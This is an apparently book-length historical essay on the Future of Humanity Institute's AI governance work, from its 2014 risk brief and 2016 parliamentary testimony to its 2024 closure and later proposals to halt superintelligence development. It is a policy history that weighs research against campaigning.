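Beckstead and Ord also wrote a chapter for the 2014 annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, a volume called *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, argued that technology is a greater threat to human survival than nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of lasting that long would be

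(1 − 1/500)^2,000 ≈ 1.8%.

They made the same calculation for *Homo erectus*, which survived for about 18,000 centuries. Assuming an extinction risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, they again put the chance of surviving that long below 2%. The correct figure is about 2.7%, but the difference does not affect their conclusion. More seriously, the calculation for humans ignores the observer selection effect that Bostrom and Tegmark had corrected for in 2005.

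Humanity has not lived with the risks from technology long enough to take reassurance from having survived them. President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three and even".

Beckstead and Ord were more careful about AI than the brief, which describes its scenarios as widely recognised by experts. They reported the answers of the most cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but warned against taking them at face value, because people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects on society and most of those invited had not replied. They also described a 2009 meeting, organised by the main American AI society, at which about 20 leading AI researchers were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about humans losing control. They objected that the meeting had included no worried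 researchers and that the participants had not explained their scepticism.

They concluded from this disagreement that nobody could rule the danger out, so they recommended "deeper investigation" and asked the government to include long-term AI risk in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for distant problems. They did not ask for limits on AI. They asked for more on engineered pathogens, including intelligence work on misuse and a regulatory system that could adapt.

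A case study in the same chapter, by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, helps explain why. A government can decide not to use geoengineering, but Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the commercial incentives behind some other dangerous technologies to be so strong that the realistic task was to steer their development. Bostrom had reached a similar view of AI in his book.

The government now does horizon-scanning of this kind. Officials use the scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* to test policies against different futures. AI's progress since 2023 is reason enough for such work, so the work is not evidence that the chapter had any effect.

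### New York, Oxford and Helsinki

On 7 October 2015 Bostrom and Tegmark briefed diplomats at the United Nations in New York. Georgia's UN mission had organised the meeting, on international security and AI, with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute. The briefing was consistent with Bostrom's view that treaties on AI were premature, because it informed diplomats without asking them to negotiate. The UN institute later sent guests to FHI.

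FHI did much of its policy work through the Global Priorities Project, which it ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The project studied how to divide limited money between priorities as different as education, health and future generations. Cotton-Barratt worked for both the project and FHI. Two of the project's members had helped write the 2014 brief, and in 2016 the project released a report on global catastrophic risks.

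In February 2016, twenty academics and policymakers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden met in Oxford to discuss how to govern existential risks. Researchers from FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism then travelled to Helsinki, where they talked to several Finnish government agencies and attended meetings at the Office of the President.

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on diplomacy and governance, came out the following January. One part lists ways to win international support for reducing existential risk, including declarations, training courses, political representation for future generations and a UN office for existential risk reduction. These measures would encourage attention and coordination. The report also discusses whether negligence about existential risk could be made a crime against humanity, which would be a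 binding and unusually severe rule, though not one specific to AI.

It is unclear whether any of these meetings changed a policy. The Future of Humanity Institute listed consultations in 2016 with the British prime minister's office, the Finnish foreign ministry and the US Department of Defense, and visits from Japanese, Swedish and French officials. Oxford's earlier case study for the REF credited Bostrom's work on existential risk with "considerable impact on policy" and pointed to his many advisory roles. An invitation shows that officials wanted to hear from him, but they may not have acted on his advice.

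### The parliamentary inquiry

In March 2016 the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. It had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, but the government could not produce one. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

In a joint submission, FHI, the Global Priorities Project, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute suggested a "Warnock-style" commission, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into in vitro fertilisation and embryo research in the early 1980s. Her committee recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. Parliament made this limit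 law in 1990 and created an authority to license clinics and research.

The comparison makes the request harder to classify. FHI was asking for a commission to study AI and give advice, not for a particular restriction. But Warnock's commission led to a legal limit and a regulator, and anyone who proposed a similar commission had to accept that it might lead to the same.

The Oxford Martin School (2016) described FHI's evidence in stronger terms, saying that FHI proposed regulatory bodies in both industry and government to make sure that AI developed safely, and a standing body where researchers, companies and ministries could work together. This is the furthest FHI went toward binding rules for AI in these years. A regulator can compel companies to act, but the School's summary does not mention any specific rule for it to enforce. FHI had little to offer on specific rules. The policy research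 promised in the SAIRC grant had barely begun, and Bostrom and his co-authors did not release their list of aims for a good policy until December.

In its own summary, the Future of Humanity Institute instead emphasised that governments should not act on an unstated assumption that AI had a clear upper limit, and that groups studying AI should favour broad principles over narrow recommendations.

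### Cotton-Barratt's testimony

Cotton-Barratt appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May, after a panel in which MPs had brought up the *Terminator* films. When the chair asked which questions legislators should be considering, he replied that it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, and that "as legislators you should not be trying to create one" (*Oral evidence*, 2016).

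He did want MPs to keep those questions in mind when they made rules for existing technology. Rules tend to last, so he suggested asking whether each would still make sense if AI became far more powerful. A rule for driverless cars, for example, may set a precedent for how much freedom people give machines in general. He also thought it might be reasonable to let machines make small decisions alone but require them to consult a human about important ones.

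Cotton-Barratt's main request was for research. Asked whether it was too early to study how to verify what a learning system would do, he said the main problem was a shortage of people working on it. Like Holden Karnofsky in 2011, he accepted that early research was inefficient, since research becomes easier when there is something to test. He would have thought it too early for most technologies, but made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme. He suggested that the government support academics, including social scientists, or conduct its own studies.

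Richard Moyes, the other witness on Cotton-Barratt's panel, was managing partner of Article 36, which campaigns against weapons that cause unacceptable harm. Unlike Cotton-Barratt, he asked for new international law on autonomous weapons, under which a human would always have to specify the target. He thought a law would put all countries on the same footing and discourage companies and researchers from developing such weapons. Cotton-Barratt said that allowing machines to decide to kill might be "a natural bright line", and that people should think carefully before crossing it. He ended the answer with "I am not sure", but it was the closest he came to supporting a limit on AI.

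Cotton-Barratt was equally hesitant about new institutions. An MP asked whether AI needed its own ethics council in addition to the one the government was planning for data science. He thought the data council might be about right for now, because it would deal with many of the same algorithms, and that Parliament could return to the question in a few years. His answer is hard to reconcile with the joint submission's request for a commission on the scale of Warnock's.

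### What the committee recommended

In its report, published on 12 October 2016, the committee considered sector-wide regulation premature but wanted scrutiny of AI to begin immediately. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The MPs mentioned the possibility of limiting AI's progress more directly than Cotton-Barratt had.

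The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that the committee had cited Cotton-Barratt's evidence. The report mentions the joint submission shortly before recommending a commission, but others had made similar suggestions. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February. Another organisation, Future Advocacy, recommended following Warnock's example, which the computer scientist Nick Jennings praised in the session before Cotton-Barratt's. In his own submission to the inquiry, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price asked for a standing body under the Chief Scientific Adviser. FHI probably strengthened the case for a commission, but the committee might well have recommended one anyway.

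Price had wanted the body to focus explicitly on the long term, because he feared that more immediate problems would otherwise displace distant ones. The committee gave its commission a broader task. It listed mostly issues that existing systems already raised, such as bias, privacy and whether people could understand a machine's decisions. Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, stressed in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI was still confined to narrow tasks and had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*.

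### What the government set up

The government replied in January 2017. FHI reported in its annual review that the government had announced that it intended to create the commission. The British Academy (2017) published a more cautious reading, in which the two chairs of its data governance project with the Royal Society welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise when deciding on principles and regulation.

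The government never set up the commission the committee had described. In November 2017 it instead announced two advisory bodies, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council. The Centre studied issues including bias in algorithms and targeted advertising. The Council brought together people from business and universities, and *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) referred to its "Roadmap". The two bodies did some of the work the committee had intended for its commission, but neither had the power to regulate AI, and neither produced anything comparable to Warnock's 14-day limit.

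Politicians were still recommending Warnock's example a decade later. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, one speaker praised Warnock for settling the moral question before the technology was available (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By the speaker's account, scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days when Warnock proposed a limit of fourteen. A limit that nobody can yet break does not restrict researchers at first, which makes it easier to accept. Bostrom's windfall clause relies on the same reasoning.

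### Brussels and Washington

FHI's staff also advised officials abroad. Miles Brundage met officials at the European Commission in Brussels, and Niel Bowerman of the Global Priorities Project gave evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, which was drafting recommendations on robotics law. This work, which FHI's annual review calls advocacy, consisted of meetings and testimony rather than a campaign for a particular law.

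In the summer of 2016 the White House asked the public for information on the future of AI, including its safety and control and its implications for law and governance, and FHI responded. The White House published its conclusions on 12 October, the same day as the Commons report. Its advisers supported research on how to manage more capable AI, the kind of thing FHI usually asked for. But they thought long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term steps were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. Cotton-Barratt had advised MPs to consider the long term in the rules they were already making, since those rules might be hard to change later.

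## What became of the institute and its strategy after 2016

FHI's work on AI strategy grew quickly after 2016 and came to be called AI governance. The institute closed in 2024 after a long dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. By then, some of its old allies were campaigning for the halt to AI development that Bostrom had considered unachievable.

### A research agenda for AI governance

Allan Dafoe moved from Yale to FHI in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which took over from the politics group that he and Carrick Flynn had started the year before. A solution to the control problem would achieve little if a company or government in a hurry ignored it, so the programme studied the institutions that build and use AI. Dafoe said in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that the group had almost a dozen people. The group became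 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that year.

Dafoe (2018) explained the problem in *AI Governance* by imagining a leading laboratory a year in the future. The laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Researchers in AI governance have to work out in advance what to tell the laboratory and its government, and what international arrangements would keep rivals from racing.

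He divided the field into three parts and compared the work to planning a new city. Planners need to know the price and strength of steel, which corresponds to forecasting what AI will be able to do. They also have to deal with the conflicting interests of developers, residents and businesses, as governance researchers do with companies and states. Finally, they need a master plan that people would want to build.

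Dafoe lists four catastrophic dangers, one of which is misaligned AI. The other three could happen even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. A government could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make itself impossible to overthrow. A nuclear power could attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Or competition could force everyone to sacrifice more and more of what they value to keep up.

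In FHI's 2013 race model, a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. Dafoe also asked whether this conclusion was robust, citing an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart.

Whatever the answer, he thought it "imperative" to look for ways to avoid a race or end one. He expected countries to cooperate more readily if they:

- saw a strong common interest in an agreement;
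- already trusted one another;
- agreed on what compliance would mean;
- could check it easily;
- would have time to respond if someone cheated;
- had little to gain from cheating.

Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other subjects of international agreement on the last four conditions. He thought it might do better on the first two, partly because China and the West then had a fairly cooperative relationship for possible rivals in an arms race. That relationship has since deteriorated, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Dafoe suggested starting with an international body to set safety standards, because nobody can check compliance before standards exist.

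The agenda is mostly a list of questions, which Dafoe deliberately avoided ranking. His group's later work was more specific. In 2020, according to GovAI, the group published a detailed version of the windfall clause, which Bostrom had only sketched in his book, and sent the European Commission recommendations on its plans for AI. The recommendations were still advice submitted to a public consultation, but the group was now commenting on rules that a government intended to make.

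### Criminals, dictators and AI

The February 2017 workshop on "bad actors" led to FHI's best-known policy report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors included people from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, among them Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

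"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in 2018, predicted that AI would change crime and conflict mainly by making skilled labour cheap. A fraudster at the time could send a million crude emails or spend hours researching one victim and writing a convincing message. A program that did the research and writing could send a million convincing messages. Similarly, a state that could not employ enough police to read everyone's correspondence could use AI to read it. The report also predicted new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice or directing thousands of tiny drones at once.

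Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse when choosing what to study. They also wanted AI researchers to borrow methods from computer security and involve more kinds of experts in the discussion. More controversially, they suggested assessing the risks of some research before publishing it. Bostrom's main worry about openness had been that it would narrow the leader's advantage in a race to superintelligence. The risk of AI being used for fraud and surveillance gave people who doubted that superintelligence was coming a reason to consider limiting publication too.

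OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Brundage had joined the company by then, and his co-author Jack Clark already worked there. Critics called the precaution excessive, and OpenAI released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This is reasonable evidence that the report's ideas had reached a laboratory, though two of its own authors had brought them there.

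### Larger grants

Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder. In 2017 it gave £1,620,452, of which £1 million was for reserves and most of the rest for junior staff. Open Philanthropy (2017) called *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far and valued FHI's access to DeepMind. But it worried that more money might not produce proportionately more results, because much of FHI's most important work seemed to come from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding and who gave junior staff little guidance. It also noted that the institute had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy".

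Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had been a researcher at FHI and had helped write its 2014 policy brief. He knew the institute's weaknesses better than most outsiders would have, but he was also less independent of it.

In 2018 the Oxford Martin School announced a much larger donation of up to £13.3 million, including £6 million up front, from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The donation was the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy and more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had together given FHI between 2005 and 2016. It was for AI safety and governance, biosecurity, and a programme in which young researchers could spend two years at FHI exploring what to work on. Part of the money depended on FHI being able to hire. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, last revised in January 2021, records $12.25 million (a little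 over £9 million) as committed.

FHI grew to about 40 staff, and Sandberg remembers desks "crammed into every conceivable space". But much of the 2018 grant was never spent. Sandberg blames the faculty, which had too few administrators to process new appointments and then stopped FHI from making them.

### The conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy

The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. FHI's staff had long complained about delays, and they jokingly measured administrative work in "Oxfords". One Oxford was the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

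Some of the delays had consequences outside the university. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen.

Other people associated with FHI put much of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that being uncooperative had badly damaged it. According to Ough, the university reprimanded staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI also bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These were small offences, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty that administered it, and most of its staff were not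 philosophers.

The faculty cared most about papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI cared most about ideas that might improve the world. FHI had catered to academic tastes in its early years, when it needed the funding, but had less reason to do so once it had a sympathetic donor. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, which was poorly received.

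Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom that accidentally reached the faculty, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but told Ough that it had set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg, who is generally on FHI's side, agrees that the institute neglected university politics and kept an informal structure for too long.

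GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, also left in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI wrote in its own announcement that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior post, and Oxford would not let him hold both jobs or let the centre keep its affiliation without him. The staff had already been considering independence because it would mean less administration and because most of the centre's members worked elsewhere.

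Under the new arrangement, Dafoe was to remain a co-leader of GovAI. One reader of the announcement asked how a group could study the regulation of AI companies while an employee of one helped run it. GovAI replied that people with a conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and it later said that it did not take money from private companies.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the email, but critics, including some FHI staff, found the apology inadequate. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology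 was sincere.

Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. The institute attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university said it resulted from a regular review. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, a spokesperson said that Oxford often considered how best to organise its research, recognised FHI's contribution, and expected others at the university to continue the work. A statement to Cherwell, the student newspaper, called the decision "difficult".

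Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has never explained the decision in detail, and the head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough. The case against FHI therefore comes mostly from its former members. Their criticism is more credible because they had little reason to exaggerate the institute's faults, but it leaves out whatever the philosophers would have said. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly broad questions in the same faculty but wrote more conventional papers, outlived FHI, so the faculty could evidently accommodate such an institute, at least for a while.

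### Where the researchers went

Many of the people who had worked on AI at FHI by the end of 2017 stayed in the field:

| Person | Main work at FHI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Machine-learning safety | DeepMind, then head of alignment at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | AI policy | OpenAI until 2024, then founder of AVERI, a nonprofit promoting outside audits of AI companies |
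| Allan Dafoe | Politics of AI | Google DeepMind |
| Carrick Flynn | AI governance | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington |
| Owain Evans | How machines can learn human preferences | Head of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley |
| Stuart Armstrong | Control of AI | Co-founder of a start-up trying to build safe AI |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School |
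| Anders Sandberg | Long-term futures | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research |

Leike may have had the largest effect on the technology itself. After leaving FHI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to give the kind they prefer. AI companies used the method to turn language models into helpful assistants. It made the models easier to direct but also much easier to sell, a difficulty with safety research that Bostrom had pointed out in 2014. Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to new products.

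Beckstead and Daniel Dewey went to Open Philanthropy, where they helped decide which other groups got funding. Fewer of the early staff went into government, though some later colleagues did. Jade Leung, who had said in 2018 that GovAI was not ready to make concrete recommendations, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and, in 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI. Several junior researchers also worked in government on secondment. These careers show that employers wanted what FHI's staff knew, but most of the staff were talented enough to have found influential jobs anyway.

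### The return of proposals to stop

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had thought someone would almost certainly continue developing AI whatever the danger. The Future of Life Institute, which had funded SAIRC, challenged this view in an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The 2015 letter had called only for research. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, including Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk.

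No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started a new AI company the same year. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

In January 2024 MIRI, FHI's old partner in technical research, began putting policy and public communication ahead of technical work. Its leaders had concluded that researchers were very unlikely to solve the control problem in time, and they wanted the major powers to agree to halt progress toward AI more capable than humans. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accepted much of Bostrom's account of the danger and argued that governments should halt development, a conclusion he had avoided.

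In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to write such a halt into American law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain warning signs of it, and would pause advanced AI development. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, a process I. J. Good described in 1965. President Trump said the same month that he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

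On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the more limited proposal that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. One possible metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it.

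Kaplan's objection concerns two of Dafoe's conditions: agreement on what compliance means and an easy way to check it. Without a reliable measure, a laboratory that kept to the limit could not tell whether its rivals were doing the same. No government or group of laboratories has stopped AI development, so Bostrom's prediction has held so far. But he was considering whether each developer would stop of its own accord, whereas the newer proposals would have developers hold back together.

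### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. He had just published *Deep Utopia*, about life after a successful transition to superintelligence, and said that the dangers had seemed the more urgent subject ten years earlier. He now preferred shorter projects because he expected AGI to arrive too soon for him to spend years on another book.

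In one of these, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggested letting private companies build AGI under rules set by governments, with people all over the world able to buy shares. Wide ownership would spread the profits and give more countries a stake in the project's success. The proposal is a more practical version of his common good principle but a less equal one, because someone like the girl in Azerbaijan, who bears the risk of superintelligence without having heard of it, probably has no savings to invest.

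*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is about the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people can expect to live another 40 years without it. If it goes well, and medicine then keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400. With a probability p that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy if

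(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97%.

This figure comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, so it does not justify accepting a 97% risk that a few years of work could reduce. Many people would refuse to trade 40 fairly safe years for a 3% chance of 1,400, and Bostrom's more detailed models allow for later years being worth less. The calculation leaves out future generations, a perspective Bostrom chose for the paper without claiming that it was the only one that mattered.

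How soon to build superintelligence depends on a trade-off that Bostrom had already described in an endnote to *Superintelligence*. If about 1% of people die each year, a year's delay helps people now alive only if it lowers the risk by roughly one percentage point. Research might not achieve that while the dangerous system is still hypothetical, but it might achieve far more once researchers can study the system itself, until the easy improvements run out.

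Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course for people alive today is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. By this reasoning, the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would probably have come too early. MIRI, by contrast, wants to stop before anyone has a system capable of taking over.

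Bostrom's late pause also faces a problem he described in his 2016 paper on openness, that a developer with a short lead cannot stop for long without being overtaken. Unless the leader is far ahead or its rivals agree to wait, hurrying to the pause may use up the time he wants to save for it.

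## Whether research built the field better than a policy campaign would have

Some people who now want laws to slow AI think FHI and its donors wasted the years before 2016. AI companies had less political influence then, and a campaign might have got rules in place before the technology became valuable. FHI's defenders reply that nobody knew which rules to ask for. FHI's responsibility for any missed opportunity also depends on whether it could have campaigned at all.

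### How free FHI was to choose

FHI was still short of unrestricted money in 2012. Maxwell (2012), in *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reported Stuart Armstrong's opinion that academic funding looked "a bit iffy, with some possible hopes". FHI was paying Armstrong and Sandberg from its small unassigned fund until it could find grants for them.

The following Christmas, in a LessWrong discussion about where to donate (Hallquist 2013, *Donating to MIRI vs. FHI vs. CEA vs. CFAR*), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that academic and industry grants supplied about 80% of FHI's income. Such grants typically covered researchers' salaries, perhaps a workshop, and as little administration as possible. FHI had to fund public outreach from the other 20%, which came from philanthropists.

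This left almost nothing for a campaign. Beckstead (2014) put FHI's annual budget at about £700,000 in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, so the fifth that came from philanthropy was at most £140,000, and part of that already paid for Daniel Dewey's fellowship. A researcher cost about £77,000 a year, including travel and a share of the support staff, so two campaigners on similar terms would have cost about £154,000. English charity law would also have been an obstacle. It lets charities campaign for legal changes that advance their purposes, but a university's purposes are education and research.

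However, FHI's staff do not seem to have wanted a campaign. When Beckstead asked what the institute would do with an extra £60,000, £600,000 or £3 million, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned larger reserves, thesis prizes, administrators, researchers in new fields such as synthetic biology, and a joint programme with Cambridge. The closest he came to campaigning was to suggest inviting journalists to Oxford and making an educational documentary. Beckstead worked for FHI and warned that he might be asking easy questions, but the answers are still good evidence of what the staff wanted.

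Other staff had similar priorities. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) recalled thinking two or three years earlier that AI safety should engage much more with mainstream AI research and become an academic field. In *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money*, Dewey (2014) appealed for donations to a "research institute" and warned readers that belonging to an ancient university did not guarantee its funding. According to Sandberg, Bostrom was already choosing questions in 2006 by how much new insights into them would help humanity.

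Funders and university rules therefore explain why FHI worked on insurance and had so little time for outreach, but they do not fully explain why it did research rather than campaigning. When Open Philanthropy's 2018 donation eased the shortage, FHI spent the money it could use on more research and training. The insurance project was partly a way to pay salaries, but Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought good work on a mainstream risk would make FHI's more speculative research more credible.

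### The case for research first

FHI's members and supporters gave several reasons for starting with research. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

- Nobody yet knew which laws or limits would make advanced AI safer.
- A campaign on a subject that most people found ridiculous would fail, or would turn people against it.
- A movement needs clear concepts and trained people before it can make useful demands.
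- AI researchers would listen to colleagues but not to campaigners.

If all of these claims were true, a campaign before 2016 would probably have wasted money or done harm. The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

### Knowing what to ask for

While managing FHI's AI strategy programme, Carrick Flynn wrote the fullest defence of waiting, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He reported wide agreement in his community that it should not yet propose concrete policies, apart from a few safe recommendations. He could not say whether AI companies should have stronger or weaker intellectual property rights, whether governments should build national AI laboratories, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents.

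Flynn thought the field first needed "disentanglement research", his term for turning a vague and tangled problem into questions that other researchers can answer. He considered Bostrom excellent at this and said he had tried it himself and failed. Until more of this research had been done, he advised most people hoping to help to build their skills and find influential jobs, especially in the American government, so they could act quickly once the direction was clear.

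He worried about mistakes that would be hard to reverse. Legislators rarely pass the opposite of a law they have just been persuaded to pass, and it is easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He had also heard thoughtful people suggest that regulating AI or opposing autonomous weapons might do harm, and that invasive surveillance or weaker cybersecurity might do good. Nobody held these views strongly, but a group that cannot rule them out is not ready to lobby for laws on those subjects.

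*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021), a guide to careers in the field, gives similar advice and refers to the "unilateralist's curse", an idea that Bostrom and Sandberg had developed with the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Suppose that ten groups independently consider a harmful proposal, and that each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

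1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Each group should therefore be more cautious than its own judgement suggests. But the same calculation also applies to a community in which any one group can stop the others. If each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good proposal, the community will block it 65% of the time.

Flynn's own exceptions weaken the argument for waiting. He thought governments could safely fund safety research, commit to the common good principle and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments, based in neutral countries. One reader of his draft thought even this short list might be controversial, and Miles Brundage pointed out that nobody knew which of the many possible ways to avoid an arms race was best. But public money for safety research was a clear enough request, and FHI asked officials and MPs for it without organising voters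 or companies in support. Not knowing how to regulate AI was a good reason not to campaign for regulation, but a campaign for research funding could have started in 2014.

It was also unclear when the waiting would end. Three years after *Superintelligence*, Flynn's list of safe recommendations was still very short. One reader doubted that anyone would ever clear up the uncertainty and suggested trying policies and learning from the results. Another, who knew the medical establishment well, said ten clever outsiders theorising about it would mostly produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. If governments are similar, some of the knowledge Flynn wanted can only come from working with them.

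A reader with inside knowledge of Washington made the most detailed case for starting early. The reader argued that officials were going to make AI policy anyway, and that if people worried about safety stayed silent, others who cared less about the public good would gain influence. Officials who first heard about AI as a safety problem might also think about it differently from those who first heard about it as a military advantage. The reader added that critics can improve a proposal only after someone has published it, and that early mistakes usually do less damage than late ones.

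The European Union's AI Act provides some evidence for both sides. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out the following year. Legislators who act early can miss the systems that matter most. But because the bill was already going through the European Parliament, legislators could add such rules before it became law. Flynn has since marked his essay "No longer endorsed".

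### Ridicule and access

Sandberg remembers that many of FHI's subjects "once elicited sneers of derision", and MPs were still bringing up the *Terminator* films in 2016. It is less clear that ridicule would have defeated a policy campaign, or that a campaign would have made the ridicule worse.

One contributor to Hallquist's discussion thought it would take a very serious movement to achieve as much as one or two of FHI's meetings with governments. But publicity for a campaign unrelated to technological risk had helped to get some of these meetings. Benjamin Todd, who ran the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, explained that the talks with British officials behind the brief on unprecedented risks came about because of media attention to Giving What We Can, a charity co-founded by Toby Ord that asked people to pledge a tenth of their income.

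The premise had a rough test in July 2017, when Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened civilisation and that they should regulate it before it was too late. No major law followed, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called such warnings irresponsible, which is some sign of hardening opposition. But a speech by one billionaire who was building AI himself is weak evidence of how an organised campaign with a bill to promote would have fared.

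In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. FHI's work had made that risk a more respectable topic, but ChatGPT, released six months earlier, probably changed more minds than any paper had. A policy campaign started in 2014 would have had no such demonstration to point to.

### Concepts, people and money

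Creating a field takes more than a good warning. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more efficient, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion five years later. Neither had an institute, a research agenda or students working on the problem, and little happened for decades.

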